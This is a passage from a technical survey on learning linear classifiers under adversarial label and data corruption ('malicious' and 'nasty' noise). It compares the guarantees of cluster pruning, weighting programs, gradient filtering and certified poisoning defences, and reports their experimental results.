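1. Cluster the points without using their labels, and discard any centre that attracts too few points or lies too close to another.
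2. Find the majority label in each cluster and delete every example that disagrees with it.
3. Minimise a multiclass version of the hinge loss on the remaining examples.

The second stage removes false labels from ordinary-looking points, which no variance test can do. The first stage still has to solve a weighting program, though. For each candidate centre and scale, it searches for weights between 0 and 1 that keep nearly a whole cluster's worth of data while limiting the weighted variance around that centre. It may therefore have to solve many convex programs, whereas Shen's learner solves one.

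Adhikari and Zeng prove that the learner tolerates a noise rate of 1/(2¹²k²), even when the adversary can choose which clean examples to replace. For k = 2 classes, this is 1/16,384 (0.006%), about 260,000 times Shen's limit of 2⁻³². Most of the difference comes from the number of clusters, since Adhikari and Zeng assume about as many clusters as classes, while Shen allows 64. Zeng and Shen calculate the constants for their own method more carefully, and their formula gives a limit of about 0.05% for two clusters, though only against malicious noise.

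The clusters don't have to be log-concave if each has variance at most σ² in every direction, but the margin must then exceed 8σ√(k/ε). For two classes and ε = 0.01, that is 113 standard deviations, compared with 50 for log-concave clusters. The clustering method also needs centres separated by order σ√k. The margin required for log-concave data grows only with log k, so it may not guarantee this separation when there are many classes. Yet a key step of the proof assumes, without proof, that the first stage finds every cluster.

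The two-stage defence can fail when the clean data doesn't form separate clusters. In the planar data, the 90 clean points form a single ring, so the first stage returns one cluster and the second stage deletes an entire class. The ring also has no margin, so neither this theorem nor Shen's applies to it.

### The guarantees side by side

The tolerances in the first six rows leave out constant factors.

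| Method | Assumptions about clean data | Noise tolerance | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component removal and averaging, Klivans and colleagues | Uniform on the sphere | ε²/log(d/ε) | Polynomial |
| Component removal and boosting, Klivans and colleagues | Isotropic log-concave | ε³/log(d/ε) | Polynomial |
| Smooth boosting, Servedio | Margin γ | εγ | Polynomial, with order 1/(εγ²) rounds |
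| Boosted random votes, Long and Servedio | Margin γ below 1/7 | εγ√log(1/γ) | Polynomial, with order 1/(εγ²) rounds |
| Unweighted hinge loss, Talwar | Margin of order log(1/ε)/√d, log-concave clusters | γ | One convex minimisation |
| Weighting in bands, Shen, 2021 | Isotropic log-concave | ε | Polynomial; nearly linear in the 2023 version |
| One round of weighting, Shen, 2025 | Margin of order log(1/ε)/√d, up to 64 equal log-concave clusters near the origin | 2⁻³² | Polynomial |
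| Sparse weighting, Zeng and Shen | As in the row above, with s relevant features | A tiny constant | Polynomial |
| Cluster pruning, Adhikari and Zeng | Large margin, about k separated clusters | 1/(2¹²k²) | Polynomial |
| Gradient filtering, Diakonikolas and colleagues | Limited variance, few points near any hyperplane | No fixed limit; hinge loss within about η^(1/4) of the minimum | Polynomial; one singular vector and one retraining per round |

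The constant noise tolerance of 2⁻³² exceeds εγ only for small target errors ε, below about 2 × 10⁻⁹ when γ = 0.1 and the constants in the boosting results are ignored. For larger ε, smooth boosting has the higher proven tolerance and requires only the margin assumption. The guarantee in the last row is of a different kind and is weak at realistic noise rates, since η^(1/4) is 0.32 when 1% of the data is corrupted.

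### Tests on data

Xu, Crammer and Schuurmans (2006), in *Robust Support Vector Machine Training via Convex Outlier Ablation*, tested a different semidefinite program, which uses the labels. (A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained on the hinge loss with a penalty on the length of w.) They multiply each example's hinge loss by a weight between 0 and 1, add 1 minus the weight, and choose the weights and the classifier together. This caps each example's loss at 1. In the example on the line, the two dirty points at position 100 would then add at most 2 to the total loss, so w = 1 would have a total loss of 2, compared with 98 for w = −0.01.

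The capped loss is not convex, so Xu and colleagues relax the problem using a matrix that stands for the products of pairs of weights. This matrix has one row per example, which limited them to a few hundred points. The matrix in the halfspace program has only one row per feature.

In their synthetic test, each training set held 20 points from each of two overlapping Gaussians and ten randomly labelled points from a distant ring. Over 50 repetitions, the standard support vector machine's error rose significantly as the ring's inner radius grew from 15 to 75, while the robust versions were less affected. The best result came from a variant set to keep 80% of the examples, the same share that came from the Gaussians. They also trained classifiers to separate ten pairs of speech sounds, with 100 training and 5,000 test examples per pair. The robust methods were significantly better on six pairs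 and not significantly different on the other four, but neither experiment included outliers chosen by an adversary that knew the method.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, did consider such an adversary. Their defender deletes points that are too far from the centre of their class, measured either as straight-line distance or along the line between the two class centres, and then minimises the hinge loss. For a fixed classifier, the worst attack repeats whichever point has the largest loss among those the defender would keep. The damage is therefore at most the average clean loss plus the poisoned share times that largest loss, and minimising this bound over classifiers gives a certificate. The certificate is approximate, because it assumes that training and test losses are close and that the deletions barely change the clean data.

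With the true class centres, the defence worked well for telling images of handwritten 1s from 7s (13,007 training images) and dogs from fish (1,800). Even when the attacker added poisoned examples equal to 30% of the clean data, no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried pushed test error above 4%, and the certified limits were 7% and 10%. But on 25,000 film reviews with 89,527 word features, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. They attribute this to the many irrelevant features, which leave the attacker plenty of room within the permitted distance.

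The defence was much weaker when it had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data. At 30% poison, an attack that shifted the estimated centres raised the error to 40% on the digits and 22% on the dogs and fish. The halfspace program has no centre to shift, because it measures variance around the origin. But if a learner estimated σ̄² from the same poisoned sample, the adversary could exploit that estimate in a similar way.

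The strongest evidence for variance-based removal comes from Sever, which filters gradients instead of points. It trains a classifier, computes each example's gradient, deletes the examples whose gradients are most extreme along the top singular vector, and retrains. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested it on Enron emails, 4,137 for training and 1,035 for testing, each with 5,116 features. Without poison, a support vector machine misclassified 3% of the test emails. They compared Sever with simpler defences that deleted examples by criteria such as distance from the mean, loss or gradient length. With 1% poison, Sever's worst error over all the attacks was 7.34%, while the simpler defences had worst errors between 13.43% and 20.48%.

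With 3% poison, Sever's worst error was 13.53%. Its error was at most 7% on 42 of 48 attacks, but in the other six the first round missed some planted emails because the classifier already fitted them, making their gradients zero. Sever could detect these emails only after deleting other outliers and retraining. A third round brought the error on all six down to at most 7.4%. A weighting program that uses only positions cannot miss points in this way, since a point's position doesn't depend on the current classifier.

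The conditions of these experiments somewhat favoured the filter. Diakonikolas and colleagues set the number of deletions from the true amount of poisoned data and tuned the training penalty on clean data. They also replaced the random threshold in their theory with a fixed share of deletions per round. Their attackers only added examples, although the theory also allows an adversary to remove clean ones.

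No one appears to have published a test of the halfspace program itself, on real or synthetic data. Shen's 2025 paper and the 2026 papers by Li and by Adhikari and Zeng are purely theoretical. The closest test is the outlier-detection experiment by Dong and colleagues, which trained no classifiers. Shen's 2023 procedure could handle a dataset of ordinary size, so computing time is not the obstacle. But the Enron email dataset would be a poor first test because it has more features than training examples, so even the clean emails could exceed the variance budget.

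## What changes when the adversary can also delete clean examples?

Deleting clean examples helps an adversary confuse the labels, but it does little to weaken the weighting program. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, introduced the model that allows deletion. At noise rate η it works as follows:

1. The adversary draws m clean examples from the distribution D, with correct labels.
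2. It inspects all m examples, knowing D, the target and the learning algorithm.
3. It removes a fraction η of them, whichever it likes, and puts the same number of arbitrary examples in their place.
4. The learner receives the resulting m examples.

Some papers cap the number of replacements at ηm. Blanc and colleagues instead draw the number at random, as in malicious noise, but let the adversary choose which examples to replace.

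Suppose η = 10% and a point whose label is in dispute holds 20% of the clean data. Of 1,000 examples, a malicious adversary controls about 100. The other 900 include about 180 copies of the disputed point with the true label, so true labels outnumber false ones there by at least 180 to 100. A nasty adversary starts from 1,000 clean examples, 200 of them at the disputed point, and replaces 100 of those with falsely labeled copies, leaving 100 of each label. A learner that must commit to one label then has 20% error for one of the two possible targets. Bshouty and colleagues showed that 2η is the best error a fixed classifier can guarantee under nasty noise, compared with η/(1 − η), or 11.1% here, under malicious noise.

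### What deletion does to the weights

The program still has a solution after any deletion, because the ideal weights (1 on clean examples, 0 on dirty ones) still meet its conditions. The original clean sample is independent, and its mean square is within the budget in every direction. The remaining clean examples are not an independent sample, because the adversary chose which ones to keep, but deleting points can only lower the mean square.

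The bound on the dirty examples' pull also stays the same, since it depends only on their number and the variance budget. What the learner loses is clean weight. Li works this out for the one-round method, which needs a margin and log-concave clusters. A pancake that held ρn clean examples holds at least (ρ − η)n after deletion. In Li's analysis, the clean examples still win if

(γ/4)(ρ − η − 2ξ)n > the bound on the dirty examples' pull.

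This holds however cleverly the adversary chooses, because it only counts examples.

With Shen's settings, where ξ = 2η and the dirty pull is at most about 4γ√η · n, deletion changes the condition from ρ − 4η > 16√η to ρ − 5η > 16√η. At a pancake density of 1/256, both conditions allow η up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, because the extra η is negligible at that rate. Deletion would matter more if the dirty pull were no longer the main obstacle, as can happen when the program bounds higher moments. The noise rate must in any case stay below ρ/4 for the clean weight ρ − 4η to be positive, and deletion lowers that limit to ρ/5.

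Li warns that this extension did not go through the same adversarial checks as the 2026 paper's main theorems, and says the existence of valid weights is the step to verify. The short argument above establishes that step for the ordinary program. For higher moments, each deleted example removes a term (w·x)²ᵗ, which is the square of (w·x)ᵗ, so the sum-of-squares condition should still hold. Li's count of the clean weight is also safe, since it subtracts 2ξ and the program can remove at most ξn of weight in total, so subtracting ξ would be enough.

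In the planar example, suppose the adversary can replace ten of 100 clean points evenly spaced on the circle of radius √2. It does best to delete the ten nearest the horizontal axis, because they pull hardest towards the correct classifier. The clean pull then falls from 90 to 76, compared with 81 when the adversary could not choose which points to delete. The deletions also free up variance. With σ̄² = 2, the ten dirty points can now have a sum of squares of 120 instead of 110, which raises their greatest pull from 33 to 35, still less than half the clean pull.

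### Deletion inside a narrow band

The band method is more vulnerable to deletions because the adversary can concentrate them where clean examples are scarce. In the Gaussian example, the last band holds 7.8% of the clean data. At a noise rate of 7.8%, a nasty adversary that knew the band could delete every clean example in it and leave only dirty ones, whereas a malicious adversary could make only about 52% of the band dirty. At small noise rates, the deleted share of the band is of order η/b, like the dirty share, so the loss can be absorbed into the constants.

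Independence is harder to preserve. The band method gets it by drawing fresh examples in each phase, but a nasty adversary sees the examples for all phases in advance. It can use early replacements to steer the learner towards a band where the later clean examples happen to be unrepresentative, so a proof has to cover every possible band at once.

Papers disagree about whether the original band method covers this case. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* lists it among learners for nasty noise. But Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise*, say the method's guarantee covers only malicious noise and label noise.

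### Gaussian data without a margin

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart give an algorithm that learns any halfspace, with or without an offset, on standard Gaussian data to error of order η under nasty noise. It runs in time polynomial in d and 1/η and does not assume a margin.

Their learner first estimates the average of yx. For a target sign(v·x + θ) with unit vector v, this average is 2G(θ)v, where G is the standard Gaussian density, so its direction is v. The average label determines θ. If the mean square in some direction is too large, a filter removes points that are extreme in that direction. The known Gaussian tails determine how many extreme points are too many.

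The filter cannot restore deleted points, so the proof must bound the harm their absence causes. Suppose θ = 0 and the adversary deletes the 1% of examples with the largest values of y(u·x), for some direction u perpendicular to v. The average of yx then moves by about 0.027 in the direction −u, while its component along v is about 0.80. This tilts the estimate by 1.9 degrees and causes an error of about 1.1%. If the adversary puts the same points back with false labels, the tilt roughly doubles, and the mean square of the data in every direction is exactly the same as before the deletion.

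For small η, the most extreme examples lie at a distance of order √log(1/η), so this stage alone has error of order η√log(1/η). Diakonikolas and colleagues remove the logarithm with a version of localization. For θ = 0, they accept each point with probability

exp(−(1/σ² − 1)(v·x)²/2),

where v is now the current estimate and σ is less than 1/2. A fraction σ of the clean points survives. Their distribution is Gaussian again, with standard deviation σ along v and 1 in every other direction. Stretching the data by 1/σ along v turns it back into a standard Gaussian and magnifies any small remaining tilt by the same factor.

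With η = 0.0001 and σ = 0.01, the noise rate among accepted points can rise to about 1%, but the tilt becomes 100 times larger and so easier to measure. These two effects cancel, so the improvement comes from the logarithmic factor, which falls from √log(10,000), or 3.0, to √log(100), or 2.1. Repeating the step with smaller σ reduces the error to order η.

The first stage needs about d³/η² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 10¹⁰ for d = 100 and η = 0.01. For isotropic log-concave data, Diakonikolas and colleagues obtain a weaker error bound of order √η.

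### Reaching twice the noise rate

Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, reduce the error to 2η + ε by testing polynomials instead of single directions. They need a clean unlabelled sample from the known distribution, but neither a margin nor the noise rate. Their method has three steps:

1. Delete points that make the average of some low-degree polynomial much larger than it should be.
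2. Find the low-degree polynomial p with the smallest average |y − p(x)| on the remaining examples.
3. Output the sign of p plus a constant, chosen to minimise mistakes on those examples.

The test is stricter than a limit on variance. Some polynomial p* closely approximates the target's labels, which are +1 or −1, so the average of p*² − 1 on clean data is close to zero. The filter keeps this average small on the remaining data without needing p* itself. The dirty points that remain must then have an average p*² of about 1 or less, unless they are so few that they hardly matter. Each causes about one mistake by the learner. The weighting program allows the mean square to be twice its clean value, and dirty examples can account for the increase.

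The error of 2η follows from counting. Each dirty example that the filter leaves in can cause about one mistake, and for each one it removes, it may also discard about one clean example. Together these add at most η to the error. The clean examples that the adversary deleted can add another η, because the learner never sees them.

For Gaussian halfspaces, the running time is about d raised to the power 1/ε⁸, ignoring logarithms in the exponent. At ε = 0.1 that exponent is 100 million, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest. The method also covers other classes, such as intersections of halfspaces, where the exponent again grows as 1/ε⁸, compared with 1/ε⁴ for learning with only label noise.

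### Data on the hypercube

The band method fails on the uniform distribution over the hypercube, where every coordinate is +1 or −1, because narrowing a band does not always reduce the fraction of the data inside it. With w = (1, 1, 0, …, 0), w·x is exactly 0 for half the points, so every band around the boundary contains at least half the data.

The learner in the 2025 hypercube paper tolerates nasty noise without requiring a margin and runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. It first finds the coordinates with the most influence on the label, then tries two cases. In the first, the target depends almost entirely on these coordinates. In the second, the other coordinates have weights of similar size, so their weighted sum behaves like a Gaussian variable and hinge-loss minimisation can find the remaining weights.

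The error is at most a fixed power of the noise rate η, plus ε. For label noise, the proof gives an exponent of 1/25. Ignoring constant factors, the η term is 83% at η = 1%, which is worse than guessing, and it falls to 10% only at η = 10⁻²⁵. The result shows that a polynomial-time method exists, but its practical noise tolerance remains unknown.

| Method | Clean data | Error under nasty noise | Running time | Margin needed? |
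|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of weighting, Li | Log-concave clusters near the origin | Any ε, if η is below a small constant | Polynomial | Yes |
| Filtering and localization, Diakonikolas and colleagues | Gaussian | Order η | Polynomial in d and 1/η | No |
| Filtering alone, Diakonikolas and colleagues | Isotropic log-concave | Order √η | Polynomial in d and 1/η | No |
| Polynomial filtering, Klivans and colleagues | Gaussian | 2η + ε | About d^(1/ε⁸) | No |
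| Influential coordinates, the hypercube paper | Uniform on the hypercube | A small power of η, plus ε | Polynomial in d and 1/ε | No |

### Is nasty noise harder for an efficient learner?

The answer depends on whether the learner has to work for every distribution. If it does, Blanc and colleagues show that nasty noise is essentially no harder. An efficient learner with error ε at malicious noise rate η yields an efficient learner for nasty noise at the same rate, with error about

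ε(1 − η) + η.

Deleting part of the data amounts to changing the distribution, so a learner that works for every distribution also works for what is left. If its error there is ε, and in the worst case it is wrong on the whole deleted share η, its total error is (1 − η)ε + η. For η = 10% and a malicious-noise error of ε = 1/9, the total is 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 = 20%, or 2η.

It is harder to handle the adversary's ability to see the sample before corrupting it. A learner normally raises its probability of success by training on several batches and testing the resulting classifiers on a held-out batch. This can fail under nasty noise, because the adversary can coordinate its changes across all the batches. Blanc and colleagues give an alternative procedure that restores high confidence with a polynomial increase in data and running time.

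If one-way functions exist, as much of cryptography assumes, the gap can be arbitrarily large for a fixed distribution. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. For any factor r, Blanc and colleagues construct a class of functions that an efficient learner can learn accurately at some malicious noise rate η, but that no efficient learner can learn to even 51% accuracy at nasty noise rate η/r.

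The construction hides a secret key in the labels. A malicious adversary can contradict a key bit but can't remove the true example, so the learner knows which bits are unreliable. A nasty adversary can replace the example and flip the bit undetectably. Blanc and colleagues encode the key so that it can be recovered after many erasures, but flipping the few 1s in the encoding to 0s destroys all information about the key.

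This class is artificial, so the result does not show that halfspaces have the same gap. The reassuring result also does not cover the weighting program, because the program's guarantee assumes log-concave clusters, and the data left after deletion may not be log-concave.

A third result covers learners that ignore contradictory pairs, meaning that adding both (x, +1) and (x, −1) to the sample never changes their output. Any such learner that tolerates malicious noise at rate η yields a learner that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2, even when the distribution is fixed. A malicious adversary can imitate deletion by adding the same point with the opposite label, so replacing an example takes two corruptions, one to cancel the old example and one to insert the new one. The factor of two is unavoidable if one-way functions exist.

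Weighted hinge-loss training is not such a learner. A contradictory pair at x uses up some of the variance the program allows, and at full weight it adds 1 + |w·x| to the loss whenever |w·x| exceeds 1. The case for using the program under nasty noise therefore depends on Li's direct argument.

### Randomised predictions and the smallest possible error

A learner can achieve an error below 2η if it is allowed to answer at random on doubtful points. Blanc determined the best possible errors for general classes, up to an arbitrarily small excess. The percentages are for η = 10%.

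| Predictions | Malicious noise | Nasty noise, unknown distribution | Nasty noise, known distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | η/(1 − η) = 11.1% | 2η = 20% | 2η = 20% |
| Randomised | ½ · η/(1 − η) = 5.6% | 3/2 · η = 15% | η = 10% |

The constant 3/2 combines two kinds of damage, as a case with 1,000 examples and η = 10% shows. One point, P, has 99 clean examples with an unknown label. Of the 101 other points, one, Q, has 100 clean examples labelled −1, and each of the other 100 has one example labelled +1. The learner does not know which point is Q or how common each point is.

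The adversary deletes all 100 examples at Q, then adds one at Q with the false label +1 and 99 falsely labeled examples at P. The learner sees a tie at P, where a random answer adds about 5% error. It also sees 101 points with a single +1 label each. Labeling them all +1 gives 10% error because of Q, and labeling them all −1 gives the same error because of the other 100 points. Any mixture of the two also gives 10% error, averaged over the possible positions of Q. The total error is about 15%.

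A learner that knows the distribution can find Q, because a point that should supply 10% of the sample supplies only 0.1%. Blanc shows that knowing the distribution always lowers the achievable error to η plus a small excess ε. A clean unlabelled sample of about D/ε⁴ points is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, where D is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class.

A fixed classifier can nearly match the error of a randomised one when no single point carries much probability, as is also true under malicious noise, because the learner can choose a random answer for each point in advance. A fixed classifier can therefore achieve error below 2η on Gaussian data.

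For malicious noise, and for nasty noise with an unknown distribution, Blanc's optimal learner outputs a random mixture of majority votes, each over at most seven functions from the class, rather than a single halfspace. Blanc also proves that a mixture of single functions from the class cannot always reach the optimal error. The learner uses about D/ε² examples and makes about 1/ε calls to a procedure that finds the function with the fewest mistakes. For halfspaces, finding that function is NP-hard in general. When the distribution is known, it is still open whether a learner could efficiently achieve error η even with access to such a procedure.
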